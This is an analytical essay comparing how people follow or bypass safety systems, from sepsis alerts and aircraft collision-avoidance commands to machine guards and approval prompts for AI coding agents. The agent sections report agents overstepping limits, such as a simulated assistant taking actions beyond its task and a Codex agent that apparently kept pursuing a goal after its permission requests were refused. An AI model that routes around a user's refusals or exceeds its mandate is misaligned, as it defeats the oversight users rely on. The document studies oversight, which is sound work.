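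The phone call turned out to be the hard part, and the plan included little guidance on how to make it. The nurse was calling from another part of the hospital, usually about a patient she had never met. She had to interrupt a busy doctor to raise a possible diagnosis, which went against the usual hierarchy. The model also produced no explanations for its scores, so she could not look up why it had flagged the patient if the doctor asked.

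The nurses found their own ways to handle this. Many read the patient's record before calling so they could describe the patient's condition along with the score. They learned the emergency department's routine and tried to call when a doctor could listen. They were careful with their tone, so that the call sounded like help from a colleague and not an accusation that the doctor had missed something. Over time they built working relationships with doctors who had at first found the calls irritating.

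Elish and Watkins call this repair work, meaning the effort people put into fitting a new technology into a workplace that it disrupts. The nurses did this work outside the software, and the software's records would show little of it, because a tactful, well-prepared call looks the same there as a blunt one. They broke no rule by adding this step between the model and the doctor, and it made the warning more likely to lead to treatment.

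A nurse who reads the record before calling can spare a doctor a pointless interruption, but she may also press a correct warning less firmly if the patient's record looks reassuring. Records often look that way in early sepsis, which is why the hospital wanted a model. Elish and Watkins did not compare patients whose nurses worked in different ways, so their study can't show whether or how often this happened. It does show that the hospital could have weakened Sepsis Watch without changing the software, for instance by giving the calls to staff with less experience or less time.

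*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool that sends its warnings straight to the clinician. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. OpenAI helped run the study and supplied the language model, which read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible danger to the patient. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the tool.

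Those clinicians did not always act on the warnings. Early in the study, more than a third of their visits ended with the signal still on red. The share fell to about a fifth after the clinics began to coach staff, give them feedback on their use of the tool, and have respected colleagues promote it. The model changed little during the study, so most of the improvement must have come from how people responded to it.

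However, a visit that ends on red is ambiguous. The clinician may have ignored a good warning, rejected a bad one, or dealt with the problem without writing it down. An observer in the room could often tell which had happened, as Elish and Watkins could from talking to the nurses at Duke. The Nairobi study compared clinicians with and without the tool across thousands of visits, so it provides evidence about errors that the Duke study can't.

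### Rare harm and unwatched work

The Dutch observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error. They never had to in 5,793 administrations, 3,633 of which involved a workaround. Even a study of this size can't rule out a serious risk. When an event never occurs in a set of independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of trials. For the administrations with a workaround, that is three in 3,633, or about one in 1,200.

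The East Coast hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied gave roughly 300,000 doses a month. If their nurses had used workarounds as often as the Dutch nurses did, one dangerous error per 1,200 doses given with a workaround would mean more than 150 such errors a month. The true rate could be far lower, or close to zero. Three students following drug rounds could not have distinguished between these rates, and the real uncertainty is even larger because doses given by the same nurse are not independent.

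Koppel and colleagues expected nurses to follow the rules more closely while someone was watching, which would lead observers to undercount workarounds. The Dutch team, which used disguised observation, cites evidence that this effect is small. Interviews can also lead to undercounting. One Australian nurse told a researcher in private that she never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen her use them. She later agreed in a group discussion that they were a normal part of the day.

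Observers can also miss a workaround because it has become established practice. Koppel and colleagues checked what they saw against hospital policy, and they acknowledge that some workarounds may since have become "best practices", which their method would miss. This is Vaughan's normalization applied to written policy. Once a hospital changes its policy to match a practice, observers no longer count the practice as a workaround, even if the risk stays the same.

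Observers also see little of what happens at night. The Dutch rounds ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and only 12 of the 91 Australian shifts were night shifts. Computer records cover every hour, but at the Australian hospitals they sometimes showed the wrong time for a dose. Some nurses gave drugs early and waited until the scheduled time to sign for them, so the record showed the dose as on time. They told their colleagues in person that the patient had already had the drug, so that nobody gave it again.

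## What usage records show

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If it calculates a risk of collision, it commands the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The transponder also sends the command to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare the command with what the aircraft did. Blajev and Drozdowski, writing for Europe's air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more when pilots comply well.

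### Collision-avoidance commands over Europe

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. In more than nine million flight hours they found 1,256 initial collision-avoidance commands, or roughly one for every 7,000 hours. Of the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, they could score 1,032. After eight seconds, 38% of the aircraft were climbing or descending as commanded, 24% had responded too weakly, 34% were going the opposite way, and the rest had overdone the manoeuvre.

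Most of the opposite responses probably result from how the researchers scored them. About nine in ten came after a command to level off, which aircraft typically receive when climbing or descending fast towards their assigned altitude. When the study's first edition appeared, FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers found the trend "alarming".

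Under the standard, a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the command comes has five seconds to react, and should then change the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the command, a pilot who does exactly this has been slowing the climb for three seconds but is still rising at about 650 feet per minute. Method A, the original scoring, could count that as flying opposite to the command.

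For a later edition, the researchers added Method B, which allows for reaction time and tests whether the aircraft's vertical speed has changed in the right direction since the command. The table gives the results as percentages. The 12-second figures exclude commands that ended sooner.

| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
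| Too weak | 24 | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| None | not scored | not scored | 9 | 6 |
| Opposite | 34 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive | 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, but want onboard data to confirm this. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that its members use Method B. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study in which 23% of responses were opposite, while the figure was 3% in European data from 2011.

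Even under Method B, pilots responded weakly or not at all to 40% of commands. They did worst on commands to climb or descend, which they followed correctly only about a third of the time.

### Slow, mistaken or deliberate

The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons, but the timing indicates that some pilots were following the command late. Under Method B, pilots had responded too weakly to 177 of the longer level-off commands after eight seconds. Four seconds later, 78 of those responses had become correct.

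Pilots made no measurable response to 63 of 270 commands to climb or descend (23%), compared with 4% of level-off commands. In 41 of the 63 cases, the command was still in force four seconds later, and in 36 of those the pilot had still not responded. A pilot who was just slow would probably have started by then, so many of the 36 had probably decided against the manoeuvre or had not taken in the command.

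EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) includes an online survey of 3,800 pilots, 1,387 of whom had received a command from the collision-avoidance system TCAS in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who answered the follow-up questions, 194 (15%) recalled at least one command that they could not follow or had not followed precisely.

That 15% is a share of pilots, although EUROCONTROL's leaflet about the survey, *TCAS RA not followed*, presents it as a share of commands. Some pilots had received several commands and followed most of them. Allowing for this, the 2017 study estimates that pilots did not follow about 229 of at least 2,048 commands, or 11%.

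This is far below the radar study's figures, but the two can be partly reconciled. Of the pilots who described what they did instead, 46% made no manoeuvre, 35% manoeuvred less than the command required and 6% went the opposite way. Multiplying each share by 11% gives a rough rate per command, which can be set beside Method B:

| Response | Survey, share of all commands | Radar, Method B at 8 s |
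|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Opposite | under 1% | 1% |

The sources differ most on weak responses, probably because pilots who climb a little too gently believe they have complied. They agree that opposite responses are rare, which is another reason to prefer Method B. The match between the sources supports only cautious conclusions, because the survey drew volunteers from some 90 countries and the radar study covered only part of Europe.

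About three quarters of the 131 reasons that pilots gave describe a deliberate override. In 59 answers the pilot could see the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight, in 14 the ground was too close, in 6 the pilot did not trust the system, and in 5 air traffic control had given a conflicting instruction. The remaining overrides fall into a few smaller groups. In another 20 cases the command ended before the pilot could respond, and only a handful of pilots described a mistake. If these answers are typical, pilots deliberately override about 8% of commands. The survey may undercount mistakes, though, because pilots can't report commands they never noticed and may find it easier to admit a decision than a mistake.

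### When pilots trust their eyes

International rules require pilots to follow every command unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the cases in which pilots did not follow a command might be legitimate, mainly because the command was too brief, the ground was close or the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways. It did not count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason. American crews have more freedom to decline a command once they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it, so a refusal that breaks the rules in one country can be allowed in another.

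A pilot who relies on sight may be watching the wrong aircraft, or the right one may change course. In one incident EUROCONTROL describes, a crew on approach kept descending because they could see the other aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them.

Michalski and Drozdowski also compared how close aircraft came to each other. In close encounters with a climb command, the vertical gap averaged 625 feet when the pilot followed the command and 297 feet when the pilot did not respond. One pilot who did not respond passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's altitude. But the comparison included only two pilots who followed the command and 17 who did not respond. Pilots who could see the other aircraft may also have accepted a smaller gap on purpose, so the difference doesn't show how much danger the override added.

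The two studies seem to disagree about altitude. In the survey, 46% of the commands that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed. This fits the idea that pilots rely on sight, because other aircraft are easier to spot at low altitude. The radar study found no clear pattern by altitude and treated this as evidence against the idea, but only 27 of the commands it scored came below 3,000 feet, so its data are a weak test of the idea.

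### Flying with the commands off

Pilots can also bypass the commands by using a mode that shows nearby aircraft and warns about them but gives no commands. The systems on other aircraft can still issue commands to their own pilots, which leaves one crew to do all the avoiding. In two weeks of airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights in this mode out of 122,068, or 0.6%. They believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the screen looks much as it does in normal operation. A technical fault is more likely where the same aircraft was in this mode for days.

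Airline pilots sometimes switch the commands off on purpose, briefly, on approach to parallel runways, where they can see the aircraft beside them and don't want a command to avoid it. The researchers left out anything shorter than five minutes or below about 10,000 feet, which removes most of these cases. The remaining cases are mainly ones where pilots switched the commands off by accident, so they don't show that pilots almost never do it on purpose.

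On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), the system was out of service, switched off or not installed. In most of Europe, an airline may keep flying an aircraft with a broken system for up to ten days. This is an **authorised bypass**, meaning one that the rules permit under stated conditions, usually with a time limit and a record. Fourteen aircraft had no working system on any day of the two weeks, which is longer than the ten-day limit.

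### Overrides in hospitals

Hospital software can prompt users for a reason each time they override it, while a radar recording contains no reasons. But the reasons users give may explain little, as in Koppel and colleagues' barcode logs. AI warnings leave the same doubt, since it was impossible to tell from the red signals at the Nairobi clinics which clinicians had been right to leave them on.

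To judge whether an override was right, someone has to read the patient's notes and decide what the clinician should have done. A clinician with a lower override rate can be making worse decisions. Suppose a hospital's software shows a doctor 100 drug alerts, only 5 of which concern a real danger. A doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 95 of them. Another who overrides 80 at random will, on average, let through 4 of the 5 dangerous orders and change 19 harmless ones. The second doctor would look more careful to a manager who saw only the override rates.

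The Nairobi study avoided this problem by having physicians review a sample of visits for errors.

### How people use Claude Code's permissions

Most usage records for AI agents come from the labs that sell them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic page gave 93%. Refusals may therefore have fallen from 7% to 3%, but the two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt.

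The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, since plans come up less often and concern what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone. But the gap doesn't measure how much attention people pay. People also reject plans because they would like a different design, which has nothing to do with danger, and most individual commands are harmless, so even a very attentive user would refuse few of them.

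Settings are firmer evidence, because a standing permission removes prompts whether or not the user is attentive. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs or delete files. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as the python rule, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 48% of users have given the agent almost unlimited permission; otherwise, about 24% have.

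Even on the lower reading, the bypass is widespread. The python rules of Codex users inside OpenAI show that it isn't limited to one product.

Some users go further and turn off the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Because the first figure is a share of sessions, fewer than a quarter of users may account for it if they use the system heavily. For example, if one user in ten started 30 sessions in bypass mode and the other nine started 10 each with prompts on, a quarter of all sessions would start in bypass mode.

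These choices also affect the 97% approval rate, which excludes commands covered by an allow-rule and people who have turned off the prompts. If many users wrote rules for their safest commands, the rate could fall even though nobody had become more careful.

### Experience and interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, while experienced users ran over 40% that way. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with about 5% for new users.

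One explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner checks each action before it happens, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. This may well be a better use of attention, because the user can see where a series of actions is heading, which a single approval prompt seldom shows.

Interrupting an agent protects against different things than approval prompts do. A user who interrupts can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file. An approval prompt could stop a command that deletes a database in under a second, but an interruption would come too late. People also interrupt to add a detail or change their minds, so a rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% doesn't necessarily mean that they catch dangerous actions more often.

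A difference between new and experienced users does not prove that experience changes people. Programmers who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it early, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users. Following the same people from their first session would distinguish between these explanations.

### Do sessions with prompts end worse?

Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where a second model reviews the actions.

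The comparison is useful because it draws on real work, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 5,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Those percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 120 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be worse overall. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each kind of session was flagged.

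Manual and auto mode sessions may also involve different kinds of work. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake does serious damage, and would look worse even if both methods of review were equally good. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

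### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 approval prompts, 5 of them for dangerous commands. One reviewer reads carefully and rejects those 5, along with 25 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Another rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful reviewer catches all 5 dangerous commands, while the random one catches 0.15 on average and has an 86% chance of catching none.

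The approval rate puts an upper limit on how many dangerous commands a user could have stopped. Someone who rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts can't have stopped more than 30 dangerous commands, so if 50 had been dangerous, at least 20 would have gone through. When dangerous commands are rarer than rejections, as they probably are in ordinary programming, the limit is almost useless for estimating how many the user stopped.

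A lab could learn more by checking what people approved. In the example, about 1 in 200 of the random reviewer's approvals is dangerous, so an auditor would need to examine about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, the auditor would need to examine about 30,000 approvals. The lab would need far fewer observations if it showed people a prompt already known to be dangerous and checked whether they refused it, as Anthropic did in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

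## What workers and safety specialists say

German accident statistics don't record whether someone had bypassed a machine's safeguards before an injury. These safeguards include fixed fences, doors with interlocks, and light barriers that stop the machine when someone reaches in. Researchers working for the country's accident insurers therefore had to ask people how often bypassing happens and why.

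*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on two questionnaires. The 940 people who filled in the shorter one in 2004 worked in metalworking firms or inspected them, and about 65% were insurers' inspectors or firms' own safety specialists. It asked them to estimate how many safeguards people had bypassed. Inspectors used the longer one for 202 machines on which they had found a bypassed safeguard or staff had pointed one out.

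DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, whom DGUV reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Nearly 70% were safety professionals.

### Is bypassing becoming rarer?

| | 2004 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
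| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Bypassed permanently | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Bypassed for some tasks | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

In the newer survey, 57.3% of respondents believed bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% believed it had increased. The totals also seem to show a decline, but much of it could come from including industries where people bypass safeguards less.

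A fairer comparison would use only metalworking. The nearest figure in the newer survey covers wood and metal firms combined, and DGUV has published two versions of it. The English edition gives 39.6% of machines, while the German edition, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6%. One is presumably a misprint. Bypassing appears to have become less common since 2004 if the lower figure is correct, but slightly more common if the higher one is.

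The two surveys also counted different things. If 100 machines have four safeguards each and workers bypass one safeguard on 40 of them, 40% of the machines have a bypassed safeguard, but only 10% of the safeguards are bypassed. It is unclear how carefully respondents distinguished between the two measures. DGUV's press release on the older study gave the 37% figure as a share of machines, although the questionnaire had asked about safeguards.

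The comparison also depends on who responded. In the tables DGUV publishes with the older study, inspectors' estimates add up to about 38% and firms' own safety specialists' estimates to about 32%. Safety professionals made up most of the newer sample, so 32% may be the better baseline. The German edition's 29.6% would then be only a small decline.

A decline in bypassing is plausible, because manufacturers and firms now have a duty to remove incentives for it. But the surveys can't confirm a decline, and people whose job is to prevent bypassing may be inclined to think they have made progress.

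All these percentages are guesses, and individual guesses varied widely. In 2004, the average estimate for temporary bypasses was 23%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so answers close to zero and above 40% were both common. Averaging hundreds of guesses evens out individual mistakes but not mistakes that most respondents share. For example, workers could quickly undo about 90% of the bypasses in the 202 detailed cases, and if they often did so before an inspection, most inspectors would guess too low.

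### Why operators bypass safeguards

In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents said that people most often bypass safeguards to find and clear faults. Setting up the machine came next, at 52.1%, followed by repairs, at 51.1%. In all three tasks, the worker usually needs to watch the machine move, but it won't run with an interlocked door open. Accordingly, 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently bypass movable guards such as doors, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

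The specialists and the operators gave somewhat different reasons. When Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 respondents why people bypass safeguards, the most common answer was to save time, followed by convenience. For the 202 machines, they asked what the operator gained. About a quarter of the answers mentioned faster work, and about as many mentioned a better view. In 9% of cases, the job couldn't be done with the safeguard in place. A specialist who sees an open guard may assume the operator opened it for convenience, when the operator can't see the workpiece with it closed.

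These reasons suggest changes that could make the bypass unnecessary, such as a window or a slow mode for setting up. DGUV also lists a scheme for rating how strongly a machine's design tempts people to bypass its safeguards. But the researchers did not study similar machines with intact safeguards. If operators elsewhere tolerate an equally poor view, the view alone cannot explain why these operators bypassed their safeguards.

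Operators also rated the bypasses as much less dangerous than inspectors and safety specialists did, with averages of 2.53 and 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues treat the experts' rating as roughly correct and conclude that operators underestimate the danger. They suggest that after a thousand uneventful shifts, operators come to believe that nothing will ever go wrong, much as people do in Vaughan's account of normalization.

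That explanation is reasonable, but the ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Inspectors could answer for an operator who was unavailable. They completed 96 of the 202 operator sections and had the operator's help with only 22 of those, so many of the "operator" ratings are an inspector's idea of what the operator thinks. The average ratings did not differ significantly with and without help from the firm's staff, which suggests that the inspectors guessed fairly well.

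The experts' own ratings were also lower when someone from the firm helped to fill in that part of the questionnaire, averaging 3.94 compared with 4.5 when nobody did. Staff may have explained precautions that an inspector would have missed, or inspectors may have been more tactful in front of them. Firms that cooperated may also have had bypasses that were less dangerous.

The operators' time estimates are also very rough. On average, they estimated that clearing a fault would take 59% longer with the safeguard working. Only 68 questionnaires contained an answer, and the answers ranged from no extra time to 600%, so a few extreme ones pulled up the average. It is safer to conclude only that many operators felt the safeguard slowed them down.

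### What superiors knew

Surveys can also show what managers know about a bypass, which a machine's records would rarely reveal. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents said a superior had known of a bypass at their firm or a firm they supervised. Only 16.9% said clearly that no superior had known.

DGUV describes the first group of firms as tolerating bypasses. Respondents there estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at the other firms. For permanent bypasses, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. DGUV also gives an "accident rate" of 36.8% for the tolerant firms and 17.9% for the others. This appears to be the share of respondents who recalled any accident caused by a bypass, since the survey had no question about how many workers were hurt or when.

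Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance, bypassing and accidents. He argues that managers are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to bypass. The older study also suggests that managers matter. Firms tolerated bypassing in about 60% of the 202 cases, and in 14% of cases, people expected the operator to bypass the safeguard.

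However, respondents to the newer survey were asked whether a superior knew about a bypass, not whether the superior allowed it. A firm would still be in the tolerant group if a manager discovered a bypassed interlock and had it restored within the hour.

Firms with more bypasses are more likely to have a manager who knows of one. For example, workers might have bypassed safeguards on 10 of 100 machines at one firm and 30 of 100 at another. If managers have a 5% chance of finding out about each bypass, they have a 40% chance of knowing of at least one at the first firm and a 79% chance at the second. The second firm would be more likely to count as tolerant even if the managers at both were equally strict.

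The accident figures have a similar problem. A manager can learn of a bypass from an accident, and a specialist who supervises many firms has more chances to come across both an accident and a manager who knew. Tolerance probably encourages bypassing, but the survey can't show how much of the gap it explains. It would be more useful to ask what the manager did after finding out.

The survey provides even less basis for a national injury count. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, cites the survey and attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards. Answers about whether an accident had ever happened can't produce that figure, so it must rest on other data or assumptions.

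### Programmers on their own habits

Most of the German respondents described what other people did. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their own use of AI agents. People know their own reasons better than an inspector does, but they also have more incentive to make themselves look good.

The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

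Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% of respondents (75 people) said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Some may save their attention for risky requests, since 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Others may have chosen the answer that sounded responsible.

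Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and what they could observe. The samples differ, but it is also easier to claim full understanding by ticking a box than when speaking to an interviewer who can ask for details.

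People have little reason to invent carelessness, so their admissions of it are more believable than their claims of care. Salerno and colleagues think more than a third of their respondents have probably become less careful. A programmer who approves prompts by reflex may not notice the habit, just as pilots can't report a command they missed.

It is also unclear how typical these 107 people are. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and warn that people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer. This could make programmers look too careful if many of the volunteers were worried about permissions, or too careless if many were annoyed by them.

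The interviews are more useful for explaining why people stop reading. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver work, they would read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked. Another stopped caring after many similar requests. Others paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox.

Programmers who approve prompts quickly inside a well-designed sandbox would look the same in a usage log as those who do so because of a deadline, but the danger differs. Quick approval may be sensible in the sandbox, which limits the damage. Under a deadline, it removes a check just when the programmer has little time to notice a mistake. Programmers in a good sandbox may need fewer prompts, while those on a deadline need more time.

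### Limits that programmers set for themselves

Even people who approve most requests often refuse certain kinds. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights, which allow changes to almost anything on the computer. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, though 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. Nearly all (98.1%) were comfortable with requests that only read information.

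Interviewees cared about whether they could undo an action and whether it fitted the task. One recalled an agent asking to delete the computer's entire C drive. When an agent asks to delete something, this person asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. They also keep backups. These habits are all extensions of the agent's safety controls.

A programmer's unwritten limit works only if they notice the requests that would cross it. In the survey, 66 people said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 15 people might break their own rule without noticing. A broad allow-rule, such as the python rule, weakens this kind of limit further.

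Limits in the software are more dependable. About half of the respondents (50.5%) said they constrain the agent in advance, for example through its configuration. One interviewee's team blocks certain folders and commands from the start. Another interviewee decides whether they are willing to share a project's data before giving the agent any work on it, so that they don't have to rely on the prompt. Both methods still protect the data when the programmer is tired or in a hurry.

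Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from pursuing the same goal another way. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Codex may have found a harmless alternative, but the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

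## Experiments on human review of AI agents

Experimenters can plant dangerous requests themselves and count how many of them people refuse, which is impossible with ordinary usage records.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI reviewer used in auto mode.

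The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that 800 were caught only by the classifier and 6 only by a tester, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would catch 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a poor backup for it.

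Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who approves everything quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command.

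The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files were at risk would probably read more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful or led them to assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. An outside vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned them and had an interest in the result.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A reviewer who blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, but the agent couldn't do any work. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most rare dangerous commands under these conditions, but it doesn't show how much harmless work the classifier interrupted while achieving its higher score.

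### Deciding in advance

People might supervise agents better if they set limits before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

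One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 decided on only ten actions, including all seven excess ones, because an AI reviewer had already allowed the other eight. The remaining 35 first wrote a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each category, they could allow such actions, be asked each time, or forbid them.

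The people who reviewed every action themselves blocked 60% of the excess ones, compared with 54% in the group with the AI reviewer and 40% among those who wrote rules. After adjustment, the rule-writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but this can't explain the gap between them and the people who reviewed every action, which was 25 points in the original randomised sample.

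The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 excess actions across the 35 participants who wrote rules, 199 triggered prompts under "ask" rules. Participants approved 133 of these, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 excess actions went ahead in total.

A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any necessary actions, since none involved reading it, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". That was a reasonable choice, because they didn't know which actions the day would require, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 necessary actions. When prompted, however, rule-writers approved 67% of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

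Part of this gap arose because people with a "never" rule no longer saw prompts in that category, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of the rule-writers' excess actions ran, so the rule-writers were more permissive overall. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show whether this is right, but participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control. Some rule-writers also changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 prompts they received for excess actions of a kind they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

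### Why Yan's participants blocked more

The people who approved every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of the excess actions, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. This table gives the share of prompts that people refused in each group:

| Excess action | Approved every action | With AI reviewer | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
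| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |
| All seven | 60% | 54% | 33% |

Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport even though the user had not asked for it, presumably because it seemed helpful. People were judging whether they wanted the action as well as whether it exceeded their instructions. Someone who doesn't want a lounge pass needs little vigilance to refuse it, but a tester has to recognise that a command is dangerous.

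Yan's prompts also made recognition easy by describing each action in plain words, whereas coding agents often show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and identified uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

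*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this information matters. The study divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file containing the full invoices. The recipient was allowed and the file name looked harmless, so a reviewer could not have spotted the problem from the request alone.

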